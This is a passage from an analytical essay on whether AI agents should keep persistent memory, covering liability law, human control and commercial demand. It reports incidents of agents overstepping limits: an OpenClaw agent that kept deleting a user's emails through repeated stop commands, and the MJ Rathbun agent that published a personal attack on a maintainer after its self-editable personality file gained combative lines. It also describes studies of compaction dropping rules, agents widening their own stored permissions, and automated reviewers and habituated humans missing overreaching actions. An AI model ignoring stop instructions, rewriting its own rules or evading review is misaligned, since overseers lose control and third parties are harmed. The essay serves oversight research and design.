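The directive would not help the supplier in the invoice case, because it lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, and the supplier is a company that has lost money. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so such claims still depend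 on each country's own law.

### What a liability rule cannot do

None of these rules depends on what an AI system remembers. The firm owes the real supplier the money whether the agent relied on a note from the first week or made a new mistake that night. California's law applies to both cases, and so would a rule that treated the AI's fault as its deployer's. If the aim is only to make sure that a human or a company is legally responsible, legislators can do that directly, and the argument for stateless design is much weaker.

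Liability rules depend on the victim being able to find someone to sue. That may be impossible when the operator is anonymous, as the operator of MJ Rathbun was at first, after that AI agent published a personal attack on a software developer in 2026. Making AI systems stateless would not solve this problem, since an anonymous person can run a stateless system too. The registers and permanent identifiers that Leibo and colleagues discuss would help more.

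Fault is harder to prove, and here memory does make a difference. To prove negligence in American law, the victim must generally show that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused reasonably foreseeable harm. A standing agent's log may show exactly when the harmful note appeared and which payments relied on it. But the defendant can use the same history to argue that the harm came from an unusual series of events. This argument is harder to make about a stateless system, if the firm has kept the inputs.

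Legislators could reduce the problem without restricting memory. They could hold deployers liable even when they are not at fault, or have courts presume that a harm was foreseeable if a firm let an agent rewrite its own working rules and never reviewed them. Ordinary people might find that fair. In one version of Carro and Lagnado's story, participants thought the developer was better placed to foresee the hacking than the user or the AI, although the developer was furthest from the event.

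Paying for a harm is also different from being to blame for it. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. One traditional argument for liability without fault, from a 1944 opinion by the California judge Roger Traynor, is that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers. Insurance compensates victims well, and higher premiums may push firms towards safer products, but it also lets a company pay for a harm without anyone there having to explain it.

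The responsibility Bryson wants to preserve includes both that explanation and a person who stands to lose something if it is inadequate. In the invoice case, an insurer might repay the supplier within a month, but the note will still be there when the next forged invoice arrives unless someone at the firm also has to find out why the agent accepted the new account number.

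## Whether an agent's memory helps or weakens human control

People who want to stop an agent in time, or find out afterwards why it went wrong, depend on what the agent has stored. Two incidents in February 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions about whether an agent should store more or less. In one, an agent deleted a user's emails after apparently losing her instruction to wait for approval. In the other, an agent that could rewrite its own personality file published an attack on a stranger. Both ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. It can use their email, files and messaging apps, and start work without a prompt.

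### The deleted emails

Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox before giving it access to her real one. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the conversation. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile, the agent kept running commands, including one labelled "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Krebs on Security (2026) also reports that Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

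The screenshot is good evidence that the agent carried on after Yue objected, but the explanation of why is her own. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. That would explain why the same request had worked on the test inbox, but not why the messages she sent during the deletions didn't stop the agent. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and continued.

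On Yue's account, the agent still had access to the mailbox, the aim of clearing it and a "keep list" of emails to spare, but it had lost the sentence that left the decision to her. The tracking condition failed because the agent's behaviour no longer responded to her reasons. The tracing condition was better satisfied, because Yue, an identifiable expert, had set the agent to work and noticed the problem within minutes. However, her test on a small inbox could not have revealed a fault that appears only in a large one.

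Stateless design would not have prevented this on its own, because the instruction disappeared in the middle of a single task.

### How summaries lose rules

Yue's explanation is plausible, because researchers have since reproduced the effect. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox to review and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted instruction to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

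The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent broke the rule in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it had kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some summaries had changed the task to deleting spam, which may be why the reminder did not prevent every deletion.

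Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern with seven models and nine rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials, ranging from none for one model to 59% for two others. The summary was the main cause. One model rarely broke a rule when it worked from its own summaries, but did so in 53% of trials when it worked from another model's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and their length made a large difference. The rate of violations was 7% with a limit of 300 words and 28% with a limit of 15.

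The kind of rule also mattered. Violations of an organisation's own rules, such as a ban on purchases above $100, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by 6 points, because the models' training already discourages them. A firm's instruction to phone suppliers about new bank details is a rule of the first kind, and nothing in a model's training would indicate that this firm wants the call.

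Developers may not notice the loss, since compaction does little harm to the work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that models with very large context windows scored almost as well on tasks when the researchers forced compaction. But in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

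The remedy is to store the rule outside the text that gets compacted. In Chen's tests, violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in an ordinary user message, but did not increase when the same rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software preserved. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts a user's limits and adds them back after each summary. It preserved over 90% of those limits, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction.

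According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), after Anthropic's coding agent compacts a conversation into a summary, it reloads the project's main instruction file and the notes it has saved automatically. Anything else in the conversation survives only if the summary includes it. A limit that a user types halfway through a session can therefore disappear while the agent's own notes remain.

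### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project required contributions to come from people. A post of about 1,100 words on the account's blog then accused him by name of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February and lists the operator and the model as unidentified.

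The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published and analysed their statement in a post that the AI Incident Database hosts as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own virtual machine and accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. On the operator's instructions, the agent set up and managed its own scheduled tasks for finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. It also wrote a blog, which let the operator follow its work without receiving messages.

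By this account, the operator knew very little. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out, and said they reacted to the complaints only by telling the agent to be more professional. The published statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably a slip for "did not". The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. The apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

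The agent's lasting character came from a text file called SOUL.md. According to the file, each session would begin fresh, and the agent's files were its memory, which it should read and update. The file also contained instructions to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down", and ended with an invitation for the agent to revise the file as it learned who it was. The operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added or changed. Spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote some of them, while others read like a model's writing.

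Shambaugh, the target of the attack, gave odds of 75% that the agent wrote and published it without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. He supports the first explanation by pointing out that the code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But his odds are an informed guess, because outsiders could not check the operator's statement or the file, and the agent's private logs were not public.

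Whether the agent tracked human reasons depends on who wrote the file's combative lines. If the operator did, the agent was acting on a person's reasons, and the condition does not require those reasons to be good. If the agent added them, it was acting on reasons nobody had given it. Either way, the post is hard to reconcile with the file's rule against being "an asshole".

Tracing did not clearly fail, even though the operator was anonymous. The operator could have read the file at any time and asked to see posts before they went out, and so was in a position to understand what the agent might do. But Shambaugh had no way to find the operator. Even a large company can stay unidentified for a while. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI system in July 2026, and that OpenAI announced only the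 following week that its own models were responsible.

The agent's continuing identity reduced this difficulty. Because it used one account and one blog, people could connect the rejected code with the attack and the apology, and Shambaugh asked GitHub, which hosts the project, to keep the account as a public record. Control was weaker because the agent had an open-ended task and permission to publish, and because the file that guided it could change without the operator noticing.

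### Notes that turn into permission

If the agent did rewrite its own file, it may have done so through many small edits. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied whether this happens in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. They ran simulated 24-turn conversations through OpenClaw with four models and scored changes to the agent's stored files that made the agent less likely to ask for confirmation, widened its use of tools or let it skip checks. Routine conversations caused such changes with all four models, and so did conversations based on real users' interactions.

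The typical error was to record a one-time request as a general rule, as the invoice agent did with its note about bank details. The fast-checkout example from Ding and colleagues involves a similar drift. The study measured what the agent stored rather than any harm it later did, so it shows that the risk builds up but not how often it leads to a bad action.

Xu, Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second model reviews each change to the files and reverses the risky ones. This cut their measure of harmful changes to nearly zero, but the second model also reversed many harmless changes. For an agent that pays invoices, losing a few notes about freight charges would be a reasonable tradeoff for this protection.

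An agent's permissions can also grow when software merges its old notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, the memory system kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when the systems labelled each note with how much authority it carried. The same review reports that once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added notes did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that withdrew the contradicted notes stayed accurate.

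Ding and colleagues describe a similar problem with preferences. A user may state a preference and later retract it, but the usual tests measure whether an assistant follows stated preferences and rarely whether it stops after a retraction. An assistant could therefore do very well on such a test and still act on a preference the user has retracted. Permissions can also outlast consent. A saved credential may still work after the user meant it to lapse, or a scheduled action may run a week after circumstances have changed. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found almost no research on making credentials expire when the user's consent ends, but they do not show how common the problem is.

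An old approval can mislead an automated reviewer too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the coding agent's riskier actions and blocks those the user has not authorised. The reviewer let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier.

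### How closely people supervise agents

A designer could avoid stale permissions by having the agent ask every time, but this works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

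In an experiment in the same publication, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was promoting that reviewer, and people may be more careful with their own projects than the testers, who had no code of their own to protect. Even so, a clerk who approves hundreds of payments a day would be in much the same position as the testers late in a session.

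Constant requests also lead people to grant the lasting permissions that the requests were meant to replace. If a firm removed its invoice agent's standing authority, for example, the clerk might restore it within a month. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

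Users give agents more autonomy as they gain experience, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable reading, but interruptions show only that users noticed something, not how much they missed. The data also cover only one company's product, used mostly by programmers.

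Yue was watching and stepped in within minutes, but her messages had no effect. Her case shows that a user who doesn't approve an agent's actions in advance has to be able to stop it from wherever they are.

People may also relax because an agent has done well so far. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would make some of the extra trust reasonable, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. A later analysis of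 the same dataset, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for signs of habituation in the comments' language and found mixed results.

In a smaller experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. The researchers knew where the faults were, so they could check people's judgment against the truth. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the hidden ones while feeling very confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the fault. The forged invoice was a hidden fault of this kind, since the supplier was real and the agent had explained away the new account number in its note.

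People are also less likely to check when checking takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

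None of these studies compared an agent that had memory with one that did not. They do reveal a limit of stateless design, because a supervisor remembers how the agent has performed even if the agent is reset between tasks. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described checking the AI's work at first and stopping once it had proved reliable. A reviewer can develop that habit even with a system that has no memory.

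People seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Part of the gap exists because plans give people more to disagree with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approving every action is becoming hard to sustain, and it lists alternatives, including reviewing plans in advance and having agents flag irreversible actions.

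### What an agent should keep

An agent that forgets a limit, as Yue's apparently did, has more freedom than its user intended, whereas one that forgets a permission has to ask again, which takes time but leaves the decision with a person. Limits and corrections should therefore last until a person withdraws them, and permissions should lapse unless a person renews them. Renewals must be infrequent enough for people to consider each one carefully. A person is more likely to give that attention to a weekly review of the invoice agent's credential than to three hundred separate approvals.

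The evidence is strongest for preserving limits. Separate groups of researchers, using different models and tasks, found that compaction drops rules, and two of the groups found that agents then break the rules they have lost. Most of these tests used staged tasks, and the rates varied too widely between models and settings to predict how a particular product will behave. The support for letting permissions lapse comes from research on how stored consent spreads and from one company's figures on how freely users grant it. No study has yet measured whether expiry dates prevent harm.

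When an agent writes notes for itself, a record of what happened supports human control, as a list of refusals would have done for Baum and colleagues' secretary agent. A conclusion about what the agent may do is more dangerous, because it can replace a decision that belongs to a person. The invoice agent could safely have recorded that the clerk approved new bank details for one supplier in the first week, but not that such changes were acceptable in general.

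The MJ Rathbun case is weaker evidence on this point than it first appears, because the operator may have written the worst lines of the file. If so, a lasting human instruction worked as intended, and the agent served its operator's purposes at someone else's expense. Preserving human instructions gives control to whoever writes them, and it protects other people only if they can find out who that is.

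## Whether commercial demand makes restraint untenable

Expiring permissions, weekly restarts and a clerk who approves an agent's notes all cost money, and a firm that pays for them has to compete with firms that don't. Critics therefore object that restraint is "untenable", which can mean at least three things:

- A single firm that abstains from using persistent agents loses money.
- An agreement by all firms to abstain collapses, because each firm gains by breaking it.
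- The law cannot enforce abstention.

These claims need different evidence. Fire exits cost a building's owner money, but governments have little trouble requiring them. Even if all three claims were true, restraint could still be right. In 1932 an American appeals court heard a case about tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, writing of some precautions that "their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A court could find a firm careless for letting an agent rewrite its own payment rules, even if all its competitors did the same.

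### Why agents might outperform tools

The best-known economic argument against restraint comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. The essay replied to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. In his account, software first calculates which action would best serve some purpose. A tool then shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought developers could set up almost any software to stop after the calculation.

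Gwern replies that the person becomes a bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, if one step takes a fraction *p* of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*p* times as fast. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm would only double the system's speed. Competitors who removed the human would not have this limit, but they would also have less chance of stopping an error. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software.

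Keeping a person involved may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the computer suggested moves and the human picked one. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

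Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose only to give advice, so it does as well as a tool where action is useless and better where action helps.

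Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The proof also compares the two systems only at their best, leaving out the costs of mistakes and supervision, which a firm has to pay. Gwern expects people to prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse", but allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop their adoption, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

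The argument also concerns agency more than persistence. A trading algorithm can buy and sell without approval and keep nothing from one day to the next. Most of the learning advantages Gwern describes arise within a single computation or during training. In the essay, long-term memory is only one of several outside resources an agent might use. The essay is therefore a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every action, but a much weaker one against clearing a system's memory between tasks.

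Drexler argues instead that bounded services can match agents, partly because a developer can collect experience from many copies and release a tested update to all of them. This should work well for general skills, such as recognising a forged invoice. It works less well for facts about one firm, such as a supplier's normal freight charge, which a central update would not contain. A clerk could keep those facts in a supplier file, so the persistent agent's remaining advantage is saving the clerk this work.

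Even if bounded services match agents, some people may still build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online comment on this debate, quotes Drexler as writing of concerns over agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, gives user demand as a commercial reason to expect agents. *AGI isn't just a technology* also calls it implausible that everyone will stop short of building fully agentic AI. But a single developer could make that prediction true, so it doesn't show that a hospital or an invoicing firm would have to use what that developer built.

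### What it costs to start afresh

A simple estimate shows how expensive restarts could be. Suppose a task keeps an AI system busy for *H* hours, the system starts afresh every *s* hours, and a person needs *c* hours to brief it each time. The person then spends about (*H*/*s*) × *c* hours on briefings. For a 40-hour task with one-hour sessions and ten-minute briefings, that is 40 × 1/6, or about 6.7 hours. Longer sessions reduce it quickly:

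| Length of each session | Number of briefings | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 4 hours | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 40 hours | 1 | 10 minutes |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A longer session would probably need a longer briefing, because more would have happened. If each eight-hour session needed a half-hour briefing, the briefings would total two and a half hours instead of 50 minutes.

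Delay may cost a firm more than the briefings do. With one-hour sessions, the system stops whenever the person goes home, so a job started on Monday morning would finish the following Monday if the person worked eight hours a day and took the weekend off. With eight-hour sessions, the person could start one in the morning and another before leaving, and the job would finish on Wednesday afternoon. A system that ran continuously would finish early on Wednesday morning. Most of the lost time therefore comes from very short sessions, and a firm can avoid it without letting the system run indefinitely.

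The estimate also overstates what stateless design requires. That design clears the system only between tasks, so in a 40-hour task the system could keep its working notes all week. The firm would delete them at the end, and the person would give one briefing. A firm might adopt a stricter policy of frequent restarts to limit the harm from a bad note or to make someone look at the work, but part of the 6.7 hours would then be spent on supervision that the firm wanted anyway.

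Human time will make up a larger share of the cost as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of long coding tasks, solving a task was 78% cheaper with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, while the saving on ordinary work was 40%. Suppose the computing for the 40-hour task cost $1,000 and the person's time costs $60 an hour. The 6.7 hours of briefings would cost $400, or 29% of the total. If computing then became 78% cheaper, it would cost $220, and the briefings would be 65% of the total. The firm would pay less overall, but a manager looking for savings would start with the briefings.

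### How long a task AI can do

How often people would have to restart an AI depends partly on how long a task it can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the most widely cited measurements. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version.

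Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

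The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is more certain than the lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) adds that the same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

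METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent were four times as fast, a job that takes a person a 40-hour week would take the agent 10 hours. Even with one-hour sessions, the person would spend only an hour and 40 minutes on briefings.

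METR also does not count repeated work as long work. It treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share them. The invoice agent's work over a month is mostly of this kind. The agent needs to run every night, but each invoice is a short job that a system with a modest time horizon could do. Longer time horizons are therefore weak evidence that firms need standing agents.

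AI agents are less impressive in ordinary work than on METR's original tasks, which have clear instructions and results that software can check. METR's update added tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. OpenAI found a similar gap in a study of its own researchers, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

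*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests a much larger gap. Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate that their models could do tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively, with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. But those longer estimates are extrapolated from a separate index of AI capability, and critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

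If Naam is even roughly right, restarts require less extra work than they seem to. A firm that wants reliable results from such systems already has to check their work every few minutes or hours, and briefing a fresh session during a check adds little effort. This advantage would shrink as models became more reliable, because the firm could then do without most of the checks.

### What customers want from agents

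Businesses already pay a great deal for AI to do long tasks. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. But these agents follow human instructions. OpenAI announced in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. A stateless system can meet demand for this sort of work, as long as it can keep its notes until the task is done.

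Ding and colleagues point out that lasting memory lets an agent avoid repeating work, adapt to a particular user or set of files, and improve without retraining. Xu and colleagues describe memory as becoming standard in general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer temporary chats because remembering is the normal setting.

Customers do not want unlimited memory. Xu and colleagues review research finding that people are often surprised by how much an assistant remembers, and uncomfortable when those memories are inaccurate or come up unexpectedly. In one study, people judged a chatbot less favourably if it had a memory they could not see, and more favourably if the memory was visible. A memory that users can read and edit may therefore sell better than a hidden one, and it is also easier to supervise.

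The demand for assistants that remember their users conflicts only partly with stateless design. A user who wants an assistant to know their dietary needs could write them in a file that the software supplies with every request. Many people won't bother, and an assistant that keeps its own notes saves them the trouble. They are mostly paying for the convenience of not having to decide what the assistant should know, but supporters of restraint want people to keep making that decision.

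Agents that act without being asked conflict with restraint more directly. In September 2026 OpenAI unveiled Dots, personal agents that keep working towards a user's goals after the user has closed the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The same Dot is available in ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, and carries context between them. A month earlier, Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relayed a Wired report that the company was testing a "Persistent mode" for its coding agent, Codex, in which the agent would create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions until someone put it to sleep.

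ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a blog post, lists nine always-on agents launched or significantly updated in 2026, including ones from Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These agents typically have their own computing resources, can access the user's accounts and can start on a schedule. Some can also spend money.

Small cases show why people want persistent agents. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing out groceries he had forgotten he had, and who is now building an agent. An assistant that waited for a question would be little use to someone who forgets to ask.

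According to Anthropic, an always-on agent is idle most of the time. When an event arrives, such as a message or a timer going off, the agent starts, does its work, saves a record of what happened and goes idle again. It needs timers, memory, permissions, a list of waiting events and a way to deliver its results. A developer can change one of these without removing the others. For example, a timer could start a system that has no memory of its own, or an event could produce a draft for a person to approve.

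OpenAI has set some limits of this sort. *Always-On Agents, Gemini 4 & Pi 1* (Hahnekamp, 2026) notes that a Dot's background research in connected apps is read-only, and that further actions depend on permissions and approvals. A Dot has a lasting memory and can start work unprompted, but these limits give it less authority than the invoice agent. The product also does not undermine Bryson's claim that machines should not be held accountable, because a customer wants a Dot to finish a project, and letting people sue it would not make it better at this.

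One feature of Dots conflicts with Bryson's advice that makers avoid designs people could mistake for persons. OpenAI presents Dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. Few people will take a fuzzy cartoon for a person, but a name and a face make it easier to blame the Dot for a mistake.

The strength of the demand is harder to judge. Product launches show what vendors expect to sell, not whether customers keep using it, and vendors have an interest in overstating demand. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent readily turn off its permission requests, which is better evidence because it reflects what people did. But it shows only that they wanted fewer interruptions, not that they wanted an agent that remembers them or invents its own tasks.

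### A firm that abstains alone

The cost of restraint to a firm that uses agents depends mainly on how much work the firm has. Suppose the invoicing firm removes its agent's standing authority, so a clerk who costs €30 an hour spends one minute approving each payment. With 30 invoices a month, this takes half an hour and costs €15. With 30,000, it takes 500 hours, roughly the work of three full-time clerks, and costs €15,000.

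Whether the clerk is worth the cost depends on the losses the clerk prevents. If a forged invoice costs a firm €40,000, the small firm would come out ahead even if its clerk caught only one forgery in 200 years. The large firm's clerk would need to catch one about every eleven weeks. A clerk who approves payments all day might also miss the forgery, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed a dangerous command.

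The large firm could save money by letting the agent pay registered accounts on its own and sending only payments to new or changed accounts to a clerk. If one invoice in a hundred were for such an account, the clerk would have 300 payments to check and could spend ten minutes on each, including a phone call to the supplier. This would take 50 hours and cost €1,500, a tenth of the cost of approving everything, and the checks would be far better.

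These invented figures leave out the cost of delay and the value of the agent's notes, but they suggest that the claim about lost money is true for large firms that give up all unattended work, since that work is much of what they bought the agent for. The claim seems mostly false for firms that limit only a few risky actions, because they give up very little.

Vendors are in a harder position. Anthropic says customers have started asking how to build always-on agents into their own products. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's AI agents need to catch up* (2026) reports that The Verge described OpenAI's rumoured new agent as entering an "already crowded market". A vendor that refused to offer memory or timers would probably lose those customers to a competitor. But it could offer both with cautious default settings, such as permissions that expire, and many customers would never change them.

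### Whether competition would break an agreement

Gwern calls using AI only as a tool a "highly unstable equilibrium" because even if every firm agreed not to build agents, each would still be tempted to break the agreement. The American military insisted for years that it would never use fully autonomous drones, but Gwern reports that by 2019 its policy papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. Drones had become so central to its operations that the Air Force could not find enough pilots to oversee them.

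War and high-speed trading are the most difficult cases for any such agreement, because the faster side wins and the slower side may lose everything. Speed matters less in paying invoices, since a firm gains nothing over its competitors by paying a supplier at two in the morning instead of nine. The firm does gain from employing fewer clerks, which could matter a great deal if its margins are thin, but it has time to notice the difference in cost and look for another way to save money. Competition would therefore wear down restraint faster in some industries than in others.

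Whether a firm breaks the agreement also depends on what it expects to lose. Liability, insurance and customers' demands can all raise the cost of a careless agent, though each affects persistence differently.

Liability makes firms pay for more of the damage their agents cause. This gives them a reason to limit payments and check account changes, but little reason to prefer a system that forgets, because what they owe does not depend on the system's memory. A firm might even prefer an agent with a long, detailed history, which it could use to show that it had taken reasonable care.

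Insurers could be stricter than courts, because they can refuse to cover a risk before anything has gone wrong. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that uses them can decline to pay for certain harms from the technology. But the exclusions apply to a stateless chatbot that gives a customer false information as well as to a standing agent, so they discourage both. An insurer that wanted to discourage persistence in particular would have to ask what an agent stores and who reviews it, and charge accordingly.

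Customers' security rules come closer to limiting persistent agency. ClawBeat's summary reports that OpenClaw's early vulnerabilities prompted new safeguards, including NemoClaw from the chipmaker Nvidia, and that vendors differ in how they handle identity, approval of risky actions and audit logs. A company that buys agents can require these features by contract. This would restrict the agents' standing authority, but it would also make some parts of persistent agency more common, because each agent would need a stable identity and a record that survives each session.

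Some of the pressure for restraint comes from within the industry. In an essay published in August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, argued that companies should build AI for people and not to be a person. He feared that people would come to believe that systems that seem conscious really are, and would campaign for their rights. He listed memory, goals and autonomy among the features that could make a system seem conscious. He objected to the impression these features create together, so an invoice agent that kept a year of notes but did not seem conscious would not trouble him much. Microsoft has not given up persistence either. Its Copilot Autopilot is one of the nine always-on agents on ClawBeat's list.

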